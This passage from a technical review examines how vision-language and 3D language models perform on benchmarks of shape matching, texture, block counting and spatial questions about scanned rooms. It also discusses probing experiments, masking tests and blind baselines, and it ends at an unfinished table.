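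Later work has cast doubt on the measure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows test pictures in which the supposed texture includes outlines of the object it came from, so a "texture" answer may partly rest on shape. The texture in the original pictures also covers the background, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that erasing it there raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Erasing the background texture did not change the networks, so a higher score need not mean better perception of shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion, based on experiments that suppress features instead of setting them against each other.

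Newer models rely less on texture by the usual measure. VLMs choose shape over texture more often than not, though less often than people do, and the wording of the prompt can shift their answers towards either one. Language may contribute to this preference for shape, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that vision models trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) achieved a similar shift by instead imitating how human vision develops.

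Pose and texture can also interact, because shading helps show the form of an object seen from an unusual side. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes a test of people and networks that used 120,000 pictures of objects with swapped textures from many viewpoints. People recognised the shapes much better than any of the networks, but their lead was smaller when the pictures included shading and shadows than when only the outer contour showed the shape.

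### Matching solid objects

Eppel (2024), in *Do large language vision models understand 3D shapes?*, asked VLMs directly about shape. Each question is a picture with four panels, and the model has to say which of panels B, C and D shows an object identical in shape to the one in panel A. The other two panels show different objects, so guessing gives 33% accuracy.

Eppel generated the pictures automatically from a large library of 3D objects, 60,000 surface materials and 600 panoramic surroundings, which also determine the lighting. He changed the orientation, material and surroundings separately and together to measure the effect of each. Each test had 1,000 pictures.

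| What differs between the two matching panels | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| Surroundings | 100% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 72% |
| Orientation, objects keep their own colours | 100% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 65% |
| Orientation, all objects in one material | 98% | 89% | 87% | 82% | 51% |
| Material | 98% | 96% | 93% | 88% | 56% |
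| Orientation and material | 98% | 85% | 83% | 74% | 45% |
| Orientation, material and surroundings | 97% | 82% | 81% | 69% | 44% |

Eppel concludes that models cope well when either an object's orientation or its material changes, but do poorly when both change. However, the drop is sharp only in comparison with tests where the turned objects keep their own colours, which lets a model match them by colour. When all objects had the same material, turning them lowered GPT-4o's score by 11 points. Changing only the material lowered it by 4 points, and changing both lowered it by 15, exactly the sum. For Gemini and Claude, the combined drop was slightly smaller than the sum. The effects of the two changes therefore roughly add up, and turning the object has the larger effect.

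Missing information explains very little of this. People still got 97% right when everything changed, and Eppel attributes most of their errors to pictures that were too dark or badly rendered. Llama's errors do not all come from rotated objects, since it also failed on 18% of questions in which the two matching pictures were identical.

The test is also fairly lenient because the wrong panels show random other objects. A model can often find the match by recognising that two panels show a chair and the others do not. A rough impression of the form is often enough, but it would not help a model count the blocks in a solid object, so the high scores are weak evidence that models capture the exact geometry.

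The wording of the question changed accuracy by up to 8%. Short questions worked better than long ones that listed the possible changes. Eppel reports the results for the best prompts.

In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) added newer models and real photographs. They coated objects in materials such as sand, spices, paint and wrapping paper and took 130 photographs of them in different places. o4-mini, a reasoning model, matched 90% of the photographed objects and 88% of the computer-generated ones with everything changed. GPT-4o scored 85% and 82%, and people scored 100% and 97%. The use of computer-generated pictures was therefore not the main reason for the models' errors.

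### Flat shapes, textures and materials

Eppel and colleagues also tested flat shapes, which they cut automatically from photographs by selecting regions of similar brightness or colour. Many of these shapes don't resemble any particular object. The comparison shapes were outlines of recognisable things, such as people, cars and cats. In the patterned versions, one random texture filled the shape and another filled the background.

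| Solver | Plain colours, same orientation | Plain colours, turned | Patterned, same orientation | Patterned, turned | Patterned, turned, recognisable outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 99% | 93% | 84% | 77% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 89% | 73% | 63% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95% | 90% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 95% | 87% | 67% | 61% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 78% | 58% | 77% |
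| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With flat shapes, patterns hurt recognition more than turning did, the reverse of the result for solid objects. Turning a flat shape leaves its outline intact, whereas turning a solid object brings other surfaces into view. A pattern on both the shape and the background makes the outline hard to find, but people had no trouble with these images, so the outline was still visible.

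All five models did better with recognisable outlines. This fits Shahgir and colleagues' finding that VLMs match things better when they can name them. But the recognisable outlines were also simpler, which may account for part of the difference.

To test how much the models depend on words, Eppel and colleagues had a model describe each panel separately, then asked a second model to find the match from the descriptions alone. On turned, patterned shapes, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68% this way and 58% with the pictures. They conclude that a model's internal representation contains little more about a shape than its description does. Another possible explanation is that the model extracted more from each panel when it had to describe it than when it only had to give a letter.

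Small networks trained from scratch for this task matched all the flat shapes, so the limitation does not seem to come from neural networks as such. Eppel and colleagues, who trained these networks, also examined CLIP, a vision model of the kind that many VLMs use as an image encoder. Comparing CLIP's vectors directly identified 40% of turned, patterned shapes, but a network trained to extract shape information from the same vectors identified 80%. The vectors therefore contained much shape information that direct comparison missed, though the encoder appears to have lost some.

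In tests of texture, the models had to ignore the shape and match the surface. With flat textures on different shapes and backgrounds, GPT-4o scored 88% and people 98%. With realistic materials on different solid objects in different surroundings, GPT-4o scored 91% and people 93%. Eppel and colleagues think models are more familiar with real materials than with abstract patterns because they are trained mostly on pictures of the real world, but only two of the seven models tested on both did better with materials. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse with materials (66%, compared with 82% for flat textures).

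### Rotation, projection and completion

*PURESPACE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a stricter test of solid shapes. Each object resembles a stepped block with several levels, each of which fits within the outline of the one below. The model sees one object and four options, and has to find the same object turned by 45 degrees, its view from above, or the piece that would complete it into a cube.

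The wrong options come from other objects in the easy version and from altered copies of the right object in the hard version. Each copy has one corner of one level moved, so recognising the general type of object doesn't help. Li and colleagues chose small rotations and a view from above to limit ambiguity and hidden parts. They gave the models 1,200 questions of each kind and gave 16 people a sample of 60. The table shows accuracy on easy and hard questions, where chance is 25%.

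| Solver | Rotation | Projection | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% / 90.6% | 100% / 99.4% | 94.4% / 92.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40.3% / 31.0% | 39.3% / 43.6% | 36.4% / 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% / 33.9% | 35.7% / 57.3% | 35.8% / 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.8% / 26.0% | 35.6% / 44.1% | 29.1% / 36.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.8% / 27.0% | 27.2% / 40.3% | 35.1% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.3% / 22.9% | 27.4% / 19.2% | 31.0% / 15.0% |

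The pictures contain enough information for people to answer the questions, but the models did poorly, and several scored higher on the hard questions than on the easy ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack real spatial understanding.

The way the hard options were made may also explain it. Each wrong option differs from the right one in one place, while two wrong options usually differ from each other in two places. A model could therefore find the answer by picking the option most similar to the other three, without looking at the object in the question. A model that tends to pick the odd one out would score below chance, as Qwen3-VL-8B did with 15.0%. A blind baseline, in which the model sees only the options, would test this explanation.

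Li and colleagues then built a system that splits the task into steps. A small network, trained on these objects, turns the picture into a list of heights and corner positions. A language model works out which view the question requires, and a graphics program draws the object in that view. A VLM then compares the drawing with the options. With this help, GPT-4o's score rose from 36.3% to 97.4% on easy questions and from 44.5% to 87.6% on hard ones.

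They conclude that VLMs fail at seeing rather than thinking. But the graphics program also turns the object, which is the part of the task most like thinking, so the improvement doesn't show whether seeing or thinking was the problem. Giving a VLM the list of heights and corners without the finished drawing would be a better test. Even with the drawing, GPT-5 got only 69.1% of hard rotation questions right. Some of its errors may come from the small network's measurements, and others from its difficulty telling two nearly identical pictures apart.

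Networks trained on only one of the three tasks scored between 85% and nearly 100% on that task. Li and colleagues report that these networks dropped to chance on the other two, and their figures mostly support this. The exception is the network trained on views from above, which scored 70.3% on easy completion questions and 67.1% on hard ones, so some of what it learned about these shapes transferred.

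## Coloured blocks as flat tiles or as a three-dimensional object

To count the blocks in a solid object, a model has to locate each block and recognise when two pictures show the same one. BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, tests this with objects built from coloured cubes. One task is to count the blocks of each colour. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, while the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. When the researchers laid out the same blocks as flat tiles, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved from 3.0% to 52.4%.

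### Objects and tasks

Each object has 10 to 15 connected cubes of the same size, and every cube rests on the ground or on another part of the structure. The model gets two pictures of the object from opposite sides, both at an angle from above, so a cube hidden in one picture usually appears in the other.

A program generates the objects and rejects any with a block whose removal would barely change either outline, because a hidden block would make the question impossible to answer. The researchers later checked the 100 test objects and found one with a block that was almost invisible in both pictures. Leaving that object out changed scores by at most one percentage point.

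The coloured objects use 4 to 12 colours from a palette of 12. Neighbouring blocks often have different colours of similar brightness, such as red and magenta, which makes the borders between them harder to see.

Suppose an object has three red blocks, two blue ones, and one each in green, gold, yellow, cyan, teal and orchid. It has 11 blocks and 8 colours, and its most common colour is red. All three facts follow from the count of each colour, so the benchmark can check whether a model's answers to different questions about the same object are consistent.

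The table shows seven of BedBench's thirteen tasks. The others include comparing two objects, matching an object to its outlines, and finding the wrong outline of a scene with several shapes. The best model differs from row to row. The last column shows the score a model would get by always giving the most frequent correct answer.

| Task | People | Best model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
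| Count the blocks of each colour | 93.3% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Name the most common colour or colours | 76.7% | 37.0% | 9.0% |
| Count all the blocks | 76.7% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Count the different colours | 83.3% | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Count the levels | 70.0% | 77.0% | 43.0% |
| Decide whether the object fits in a container | 73.3% | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Decide whether a column has more than three blocks | 63.3% | 90.0% | 77.0% |

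Thirty people answered one question per task, so the 93.3% means 28 of them got every colour count right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 78.7% to 98.2%, and even its lower end is far above the best model's score.

The models include twelve open models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and four proprietary ones: GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The proprietary models came out between August 2025 and March 2026, so newer models may do better. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average of any model over all thirteen tasks, at 51.5%, compared with 70.0% for people.

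The best models did better than people on the container and column tasks, which need only a yes-or-no answer. To decide whether an object fits in a container, a model needs the object's length, width and height, but not the position of every block. The column result is less impressive because always giving the more common answer would also have beaten people.

### Exact match and errors in individual counts

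BedBench scores the colour counts by exact match, and the test objects have nearly eight colours on average. If a model got each of eight counts right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To match the human score of 93.3%, it would have to get each one right about 99% of the time.

Exact match therefore exaggerates the difference between models and people, but the models' individual counts were also poor. Without extended reasoning, the twelve open models correctly counted the colours present in an object 32.5% of the time on average, and Qwen3.5-27B did so 48.2% of the time. About 62% of these colours appear on just one block, so a model that answered "one" for every colour would have counted more of them correctly, though it would also have reported colours that were not there.

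The errors were usually small. Allowing each count to be off by one would have raised the open models' average score from 0.7% to 20.9%. But an error of one block is large when a colour has only one or two blocks.

The models counted too many blocks for 52.7% of the colours present and too few for 14.8%. They may have counted blocks twice when both pictures showed them, but the researchers did not test this directly.

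The length of the answer does not seem to be the main problem. When the researchers asked about each of the twelve colours separately and combined the answers, accuracy on the colours present hardly changed, at 33.2%. No combined answer was completely right, partly because the models now reported blocks for about half of the absent colours.

The sample answer in the prompt contributed to the errors. It had 28 blocks, more than twice as many as a typical object. When the researchers replaced it with a sample of 11 blocks, Qwen3.5-27B correctly counted the blocks for 58.9% of the colours present, up from 48.2%, but its exact-match score rose only from 3.0% to 5.0%.

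### The same blocks as flat tiles

The flat version tests whether the model can identify and count the colours without having to interpret a solid object. For each object, the researchers drew one picture with a separate square tile for every block. The tiles had the same colours and black edges as the blocks, did not touch, and appeared in random positions. Only the first sentence of the prompt changed, to describe the new picture.

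The tiles do not show the object's shape, so the two versions do not contain the same information in general. But both show enough to count the blocks of each colour, except for the one object with a hidden block.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Solid object | Flat tiles |
|---|---|---|
| All counts right | 3.0% | 52.4% |
| All counts right, with gold and yellow merged | 6.0% | 89.8% |
| Colours present counted correctly | 48.2% | 91.0% |
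| Average total reported (correct average: 11.4 blocks) | 14.9 | 11.5 |

The model still gave 238 wrong answers on tiles over five runs, and in 187 of them the only mistake was to report one gold tile as yellow. The researchers also scored the answers with gold and yellow treated as one colour. They chose this after seeing the errors, which would normally call for caution, but the model also got every count right for all 34 objects that had no gold blocks, a result that does not depend on merging colours.

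Merging the colours raised the score on solid objects by only 3 points, so the model's poor score there has little to do with confusing gold and yellow, or with counting about eleven coloured items in general. The sample answer of 28 blocks can't explain the difference either, because the prompt for the tiles also included it.

The comparison doesn't show which feature of the solid version causes the difficulty, because several things change at once:

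- Blocks hide parts of other blocks, while every tile is fully visible.
- The solid object appears in two pictures, so the model has to avoid counting a block twice, while each tile appears once.
- The blocks touch and appear at an angle, while the tiles are separate and face the viewer. The sides of a block may also differ in shade.

Any of these causes could matter. In iVISPAR, the sliding puzzle, models did much worse with the perspective view than with the flat view, even though no objects were stacked. Showing a single flat layer of blocks from two opposite sides could separate some of the causes, because almost nothing would be hidden but the model would still see every block twice.

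Only Qwen3.5-27B took the test with tiles, so the size of the effect may differ for other models. People did not count the tiles, but they scored 93.3% on solid objects, which leaves little room for improvement.

### Recovering the counts with a probe

When a model miscounts the blocks, either its image encoder has lost the necessary information or the rest of the model has failed to use it. A probe, a small predictor of a particular property from a model's internal vectors, can help distinguish these cases. Researchers run many pictures through the model without changing it, save the vectors at some stage, train the probe to predict the known answers from them, and test it on new pictures.

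BedBench's main probes were trained on 800 separately generated objects and tested on the 100 benchmark objects. The simplest probe first averaged all the patch vectors in each picture. The attention probe learned which patches to give more weight, and another probe estimated how much each patch contributed to each colour's count and added up the estimates. The table shows how often all the counts were right.

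| Source of the counts | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Encoder output, averaged | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| Encoder output, attention probe | 61.7% | 44.7% |
| Encoder output, sum over patches | 77.0% | 37.3% |
| Connector output, attention probe | 65.0% | not tested |

In Qwen3.5-27B, the connector reduces the 676 vectors for each picture to 169 before passing them to the language model. This step could have removed the details needed for counting, but the attention probe did about as well after it as before. The probe recovered every count for 65.0% of the objects from the 169 vectors, while the language model gave much worse answers from the same vectors.

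Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference with the coloured squares of *Grid2Matrix*. Probes of the encoders in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B identified every cell of 32-by-32 grids correctly, while Qwen3-VL-8B's own answers were close to chance on 12-by-12 grids. These probes used vectors from before the connector, so the information could still have been lost in the connector. BedBench's probe of the connector output makes that explanation less likely for the colour counts in Qwen3.5-27B.

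### Limits of probes

A successful probe shows that the vectors contain enough information to predict the answer, but not that the model uses that information. BedBench's probes also have trained layers, so they may calculate the counts themselves from simpler information about colours and positions. They might estimate a count partly from the area that a colour covers, without separating the individual blocks.

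The comparison of 65.0% with 3.0% is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 800 objects with correct answers and the model had no such training. The difference therefore doesn't show that the counts were already present in the model and only missing from its answers.

A failed probe also doesn't show that information is missing. BedBench's first probes averaged the vectors and were trained on only about 80 objects at a time. They got all the counts right for at most 3.5% of objects, about as rarely as the models did. The attention probe at the connector output scored 28.0% with 200 training objects, 49.7% with 400 and 65.0% with 800, and might have improved further with more.

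To show that a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the model's answer changes. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, with a small model they trained to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. Their probe checked each position for a black stone. When they masked the vectors of one to five stones the probe had found, the model's answer fell by exactly the number masked. The model must therefore have used those vectors to count.

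The training pictures had at most 49 black stones, although the model had also learned to count up to 99 characters in text. It never gave the right number for pictures with 50 or more stones. The probe still found every stone on boards with up to 120. When the model had to judge whether a picture of 50 to 99 stones and a list of characters had the same number of items, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model registered the quantity but could not connect it to the right number word.

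The probe's total is weaker evidence for this than the comparison task, because the researchers added up the stones outside the model. The total shows that the model's encoder distinguished the stones, but the model itself may not have counted them. The masking test covered only boards with up to 49 stones, where the model already counted correctly. BedBench has no similar test for its colour counts.

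A change can improve a model's answers without helping it use the picture. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) tested this by replacing the picture after such a change, and found that the improvement could remain when the model was given only a blank grey image.

### Training on the colour counts

For a fairer comparison with the probe, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on the same 800 objects. They used LoRA, as Sun and colleagues did, and trained only the language model, not the encoder or connector. The share of objects with every count right rose from 3.0% to 68.6%, close to the 65.0% that the probe reached from the connector output.

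This result supports the probe's evidence. The unchanged encoder and connector must have passed on enough information for most objects, and the language model could learn to use it. The original failure therefore came largely from how the language model processed the pictures, at least on this task.

The trained model still scored 25 points below people. It had also learned from objects made by the same program as the test objects, in the same colours and drawing style, so its score doesn't show that it can count the parts of solid objects in general.

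*3ViewSense* (2026) proposes a different way to train models for tasks that include counting partly hidden blocks. The model first learns to infer the front, left and top views of a scene from a single picture, then to answer from those views. The views give the model a flat description as an intermediate step, whereas BedBench's training provided only the final counts.

### Recovering the counts and using them

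The most common colour is easy to identify once the blocks of each colour have been counted. BedBench tested whether the trained Qwen3.5-27B could identify it without extended reasoning. If colours tied for first place, the model had to name all of them.

| What the model received | Most common colours right |
|---|---|
| The two pictures | 35.0% |
| Its own counts as text, without pictures | 74.2% |
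| The correct counts as text, without pictures | 99.0% |

The model named the most common colours correctly more than twice as often from its own written counts as from the pictures it had counted. Errors in those counts explain nearly all its mistakes with the text. When every count was right, it named the colours correctly 99.4% of the time from the text, but only 40.8% of the time from the pictures.

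The trained model could thus recover the counts from the pictures and find the largest number in a list, but it often failed to combine the two steps when asked directly. One possible reason is that it had to answer at once, without writing down the counts. This would resemble the shortened reasoning that Sun and colleagues found when models received questions as images. One way to test this explanation would be to have the model write the counts before naming the most common colours, with the pictures still available.

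Training on the counts raised accuracy on related questions, from 18.0% to 35.0% for the most common colours and from 45.2% to 69.6% for the number of different colours. But these gains were much smaller than they would have been if the model had used its counts each time.

Models without this training were also inconsistent. The twelve open models named the colours that were most common according to their own counts for only 21.6% of objects, and the four proprietary models did so for 39.0%. Both figures are well above chance (about 2% for the open models). But if the models had based both answers on the same count, the answers would have agreed even when the count was wrong.

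The total number of blocks shows the same problem. When asked for the total, the open models gave the sum of their own colour counts for only 4.0% of objects, no more often than chance. Their direct answers were right 31.8% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the sums. Answering "10" every time would have scored 34.0%, so the direct answers don't show that the models could count the blocks.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and visual cues

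Extended reasoning with a budget of 1,024 tokens raised the open models' average on the colour counts only from 0.7% to 1.0%. Reasoning helped more with tasks that a model can easily break into written steps. Accuracy on the number of different colours rose from 27.1% to 41.0%, and on whether an object fits in a container from 58.8% to 72.6%.

Reasoning lowered average accuracy on the total number of blocks from 29.2% to 20.2%. With a larger budget of 4,096 tokens, the average for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B still fell, from 37.4% without reasoning to 19.8%. Part of this drop may reflect fewer lucky guesses, since a model that stops giving a common answer such as "10" can lose accuracy even if it perceives the object just as well.

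The researchers also read 65 samples of reasoning from seven models. Of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the picture. The models often kept reasoning from the mistake instead of correcting it, and open models often repeated earlier steps until they ran out of tokens. The written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and for some proprietary models the researchers had only summaries of it.

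From the 0.8B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5, accuracy rose by 18 to 42 percentage points on six tasks, including the container and column tasks. On the colour counts, it rose only from 0% to 3.0%.

The improvements probably come less from better encoders than from better use of what the encoders provide. Simple probes recovered the total number of blocks, colours and levels about equally well from small and large encoders. *Grid2Matrix* provides even clearer evidence, since the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL use the same size and type of encoder, but the 32B version transcribed grids much better.

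Adding coordinate axes to the pictures did not help either. The average score for the colour counts fell from 0.7% to 0.5%, and accuracy on the container task fell by 4.1 points. Colouring grey objects helped with some tasks. The largest gain was in deciding which of two pictures shows the object that cast a set of outlines, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 59.4% (guessing would give 50%). Unlike axes, which show only directions, colours can mark matching parts in different views.

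### Scores without the pictures

On some BedBench tasks, models can get many answers right without seeing the pictures. The researchers retested Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash without the images. All three answered that every object had three levels, which was right 43% of the time. They also answered that no two touching blocks had the same colour, which was right 51% of the time, compared with only 53% to 61% when they had the pictures.

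On the column task, Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.6% with the pictures. Without them, it gave the same answer every time and scored 77.0%, because that answer happened to be the more common one. Gemma 4 31B always gave the opposite answer without the pictures and scored 23.0%. Both models had equally little information about the objects, so the 54-point difference was luck. Questions about scanned rooms also need a baseline measured without the visual input.

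The form of the answer can inflate scores even more. In one control, the question about the total number of blocks became multiple-choice, with five options in order of size and the correct one always in the middle. The open models' average rose by 39 points. Gemma 4 31B scored 78.0% with the pictures. Without them, it always chose the middle option and so scored 100%.

The colour counts are much harder to guess. All three models scored 0% on them without the pictures, and giving the same answer every time would be right for at most 1% of objects. So Qwen3.5-27B can't have reached 52.4% on the tiles, or 68.6% on solid objects after training, by repeating a common answer.

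## Rooms as descriptions, video frames or point clouds

A scanned room is much harder to convert to another format than a stack of coloured blocks, because no list or set of pictures contains everything in it. 3D LLMs receive the room as a point cloud, which includes distances that photographs lack, so they should be better at answering questions about where things are. In *The Point, the Vision and the Text*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models the same rooms as point clouds, video frames and written descriptions.

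### One room in three formats

Most of the rooms come from ScanNet, a collection of real interiors filmed with a camera that records colour and depth. All three formats start from such a recording:

- For the point cloud, software uses the depth and the camera's position to place the pixels in space. Models that encode the whole room at once receive 5,000 points. Models that encode one object at a time, such as LEO, receive 40 objects, each as a single token.
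- For the images, the researchers take 64 evenly spaced frames and join them into one large picture.
- For the text, a captioning model describes each object in the frames. The resulting list gives every object's category, location, size and appearance.

The questions come from ScanQA, an older set of questions about ScanNet rooms. Zhang and colleagues turned each spatial relation in it into four questions, which make up the main part of their benchmark, ScanReQA. If a lamp stands to the left of a bed, the model has to answer:

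1. What is to the left of the bed? (The lamp.)
2. Where is the lamp relative to the bed? (To the left.)
3. What is to the right of the lamp? (The bed.)
4. Where is the bed relative to the lamp? (To the right.)

A model gets credit for the relation only if it answers all four questions correctly. A language model drafted the questions, and 5,523 remained after people checked them.

### Scores by format

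Zhang and colleagues masked parts of the input of five 3D LLMs to find out which formats the models use. The table shows the average share of single questions answered correctly, calculated from the published scores. "Colour or images" means the models received no coordinates.

| Input besides the question | ScanQA | ScanReQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.5% | 21.9% |
| Colour or images | 21.6% | 24.6% |
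| Point cloud without colour or images | 26.5% | 27.8% |
| Object list | 36.0% | 30.7% |
| Usual input (point cloud with colour or images) | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Usual input and object list | 43.3% | 35.0% |

On average, the point cloud helped, but on ScanQA the object list alone worked better than the input the models were designed for. Results varied widely between models. On ScanReQA, LEO's score doubled from 21.7% with no scene to 43.5% with its usual input, while Chat-3D v2 scored 23.9% with no scene and 23.1% with its usual input. On ScanQA, 3D-LLM did worse with the object list (22.4%) than with no scene (30.5%).

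The next table shows how often models answered all four questions about a relation correctly.

| Model | Main input | Trained for questions about rooms | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Object list | No | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Video frames | No | 7.3% |
| GPT4Scene | Video frames | Yes | 12.2% |
| Video-3D-LLM | Video frames | Yes | 10.3% |
| LEO | Point cloud | Yes | 11.2% |
| Chat-Scene | Point cloud and images | Yes | 8.4% |
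| 3D-LLM | Point cloud and images | Yes | 5.7% |
| LL3DA | Point cloud | Yes | 5.3% |
| Chat-3D v2 | Point cloud | Yes | 1.0% |

These scores look very low partly because four answers have to be right at once. LEO answered 43.5% of single questions correctly. If its four answers were independent, it would get all four right 3.6% of the time (0.435⁴), but it actually did so 11.2% of the time. Its correct answers therefore cluster on the same relations. This could be because it recognises some relations and not others, or because some relations are easier to guess.

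The models did much worse on the two reversed questions than on the two original ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reason backwards from a relation they can identify. But a reversed question can have several good answers. For example, the lamp may have a bed, a chair and a window to its right, but only the bed counts as correct.

GPT-5.4's result reverses an earlier one. In the first version of the study, from 2025, GPT-4o got all four questions right for 17.7% of relations from text and 4.5% from images. Those descriptions could state the relations between objects outright, which sometimes let a model copy the answer, so Zhang and colleagues later replaced them with the object list. The two results come from different models, but a newer model is unlikely to do so much worse from text unless the text had become less helpful. If the masking tests used the earlier descriptions,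 their results also overstate how well the object list works.

### Unequal training and unequal information

Training also complicates the comparison between formats, because the 3D LLMs were trained on questions about scanned rooms and GPT-5.4 was not. This training teaches a model the kind of answer that scores well, such as "brown" instead of "a brown wooden cabinet". Zhang and colleagues used a lenient form of exact match that accepts some differences in wording, but this can't remove the advantage entirely.

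GPT4Scene and Video-3D-LLM allow a fairer comparison, since they also had such training. They averaged 11.3%, while the five models that use point clouds averaged 6.3%. But Video-3D-LLM also uses the depth recorded with each frame, so its score does not come from ordinary pictures alone.

The object list names every object and gives its location in numbers, so a model that reads it doesn't have to recognise anything. The frames show more detail, but joining 64 of them into one picture makes each very small. Each is only 128 pixels wide if the frames form eight columns and the model resizes the picture to 1,024 pixels across. GPT-5.4 might therefore score higher than 7.3% if it were given the frames separately.

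A point cloud also lacks a viewpoint. A shelf that is to the left of a door when seen from inside the room is to the right of it when seen from the corridor, and a point cloud can be viewed from either side. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-aware 3D Large Multimodal Models*, had a language model sort the questions in ScanQA and found that 46.7% depend on directions like these, although ScanQA doesn't specify the observer's position. Video frames show the room from the camera's position, which gives some hint of the intended viewpoint. SQA3D, another set of questions about ScanNet rooms, avoids the problem by giving the observer's position and orientation, as *ViewMind3D* (2026) points out.

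Liu and colleagues supplied the missing viewpoint by choosing a suitable camera position from the original recording and turning the point cloud to match. After training with these viewpoints, the model 3D-LLaVA answered 40.3% of the direction questions in ScanQA correctly, up from 37.8%. Its accuracy on the other questions rose from 52.4% to 53.3%. The missing viewpoint seems to explain only a small part of the model's errors, or else the model made little use of the viewpoint it was given.

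The gain was much larger when the model had to mark the object that a sentence describes. The overlap between the marked region and the correct one rose from 42.6% to 55.4%. But Liu and colleagues chose each viewpoint by checking which cameras could see the correct object, so the viewpoint indicated roughly where to look. The overlap was 68.5% when they always chose the camera that saw the most of the object, and 39.0% when they chose viewpoints at random.

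### Attention to the point cloud

Some researchers look inside the model to see whether it uses the point cloud. They often measure attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token. Zhang and colleagues found that LEO's answers put far more attention on text tokens than on the tokens for objects in the room.

However, attention can be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the objects, LEO still put most of its attention on the first few, whatever they were. Masking those objects' tokens did not lower its accuracy on ScanReQA and raised it on ScanQA from 29.5% to 31.8%. Language models and VLMs also attend to certain positions regardless of their content, a pattern known as an attention sink.

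Masking the objects each question was about gives better evidence, because it tests whether the answers change. It lowered LEO's accuracy from 29.5% to 26.5% on ScanQA and from 28.5% to 26.3% on ScanReQA. LEO therefore used these objects, but it kept most of its accuracy without them. One reason may be that LEO's encoder also records relations between objects, so a bed's token may contain information about the lamp beside it. LEO may also have guessed from the rest of the furniture.

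In another test, Zhang and colleagues masked a growing share of the object tokens. Accuracy on ScanQA hardly changed until about 90% were gone, then dropped sharply. They infer that the model relies mainly on a small part of the point cloud. But if they masked tokens at random, the objects in the question would usually have disappeared long before then. The result would then suggest that almost any few objects were enough to maintain accuracy, perhaps because they show whether the room is a kitchen or a bathroom. On SQA3D, accuracy dropped only slightly even when nearly all the tokens were gone.

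Zhang and colleagues also used a technique called the logit lens to translate LEO's internal vectors into words at each layer. In some examples, the vector for an object turned into the object's name. In one failure, LEO attended to the right object but gave it the wrong name, and in another it named an object correctly but attended to the wrong ones. These few examples show ways the model can fail, but not how common each is.

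A separate part of ScanReQA asks directly for an object's coordinates in multiple-choice form. LEO answered 0.3% of these questions correctly, but 99.2% of its responses were irrelevant to the question, so the score doesn't show that it lacks the coordinates. 3D-LLM and Chat-Scene mostly gave relevant answers and got 24.2% and 23.4% right. Random guessing would get about 25% right if each question had four options.

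### Answers learned without the room

Masking the scene at test time is a weak way to measure guessing, because a model trained with point clouds may fail when it gets none. Training a model without the scene from the start gives a stronger blind baseline. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained LEO and Chat-Scene this way, using only the text of the questions and answers.

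| Model and test | Trained and tested with the scene | Trained and tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| LEO, SQA3D | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Chat-Scene, SQA3D | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| LEO, ScanQA | 32.3% | 33.0% |

The scene gave LEO almost no advantage. The blind version of Chat-Scene lost 5.8 points but still did better on SQA3D than 3D-LLM (49.6%) and Chat-3D v2 (48.1%) did with the scene. When Ma and colleagues removed the scene from the ordinary LEO only at test time, it scored 43.3%, so this simpler test underestimates by more than 7 points how well a model can learn to guess.

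The wording of some questions reveals the answer. In one, the instrument described as "ebony and ivory" is a piano, and in another, the object on the left that lets in natural light is a window. Knowing what these descriptions usually refer to is useful in a real room too, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is both a shortcut and a legitimate aid.

### Removing the guessable questions

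Ma and colleagues built a harder benchmark, Real-3DQA, by removing guessable questions from SQA3D. They compared LEO, Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM with blind versions of the same models, and removed any question that at least one of the models and its blind version both answered correctly. They also removed questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly from the text. Of 3,519 questions, 1,485 remained.

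| Model | SQA3D | Real-3DQA |
|---|---|---|
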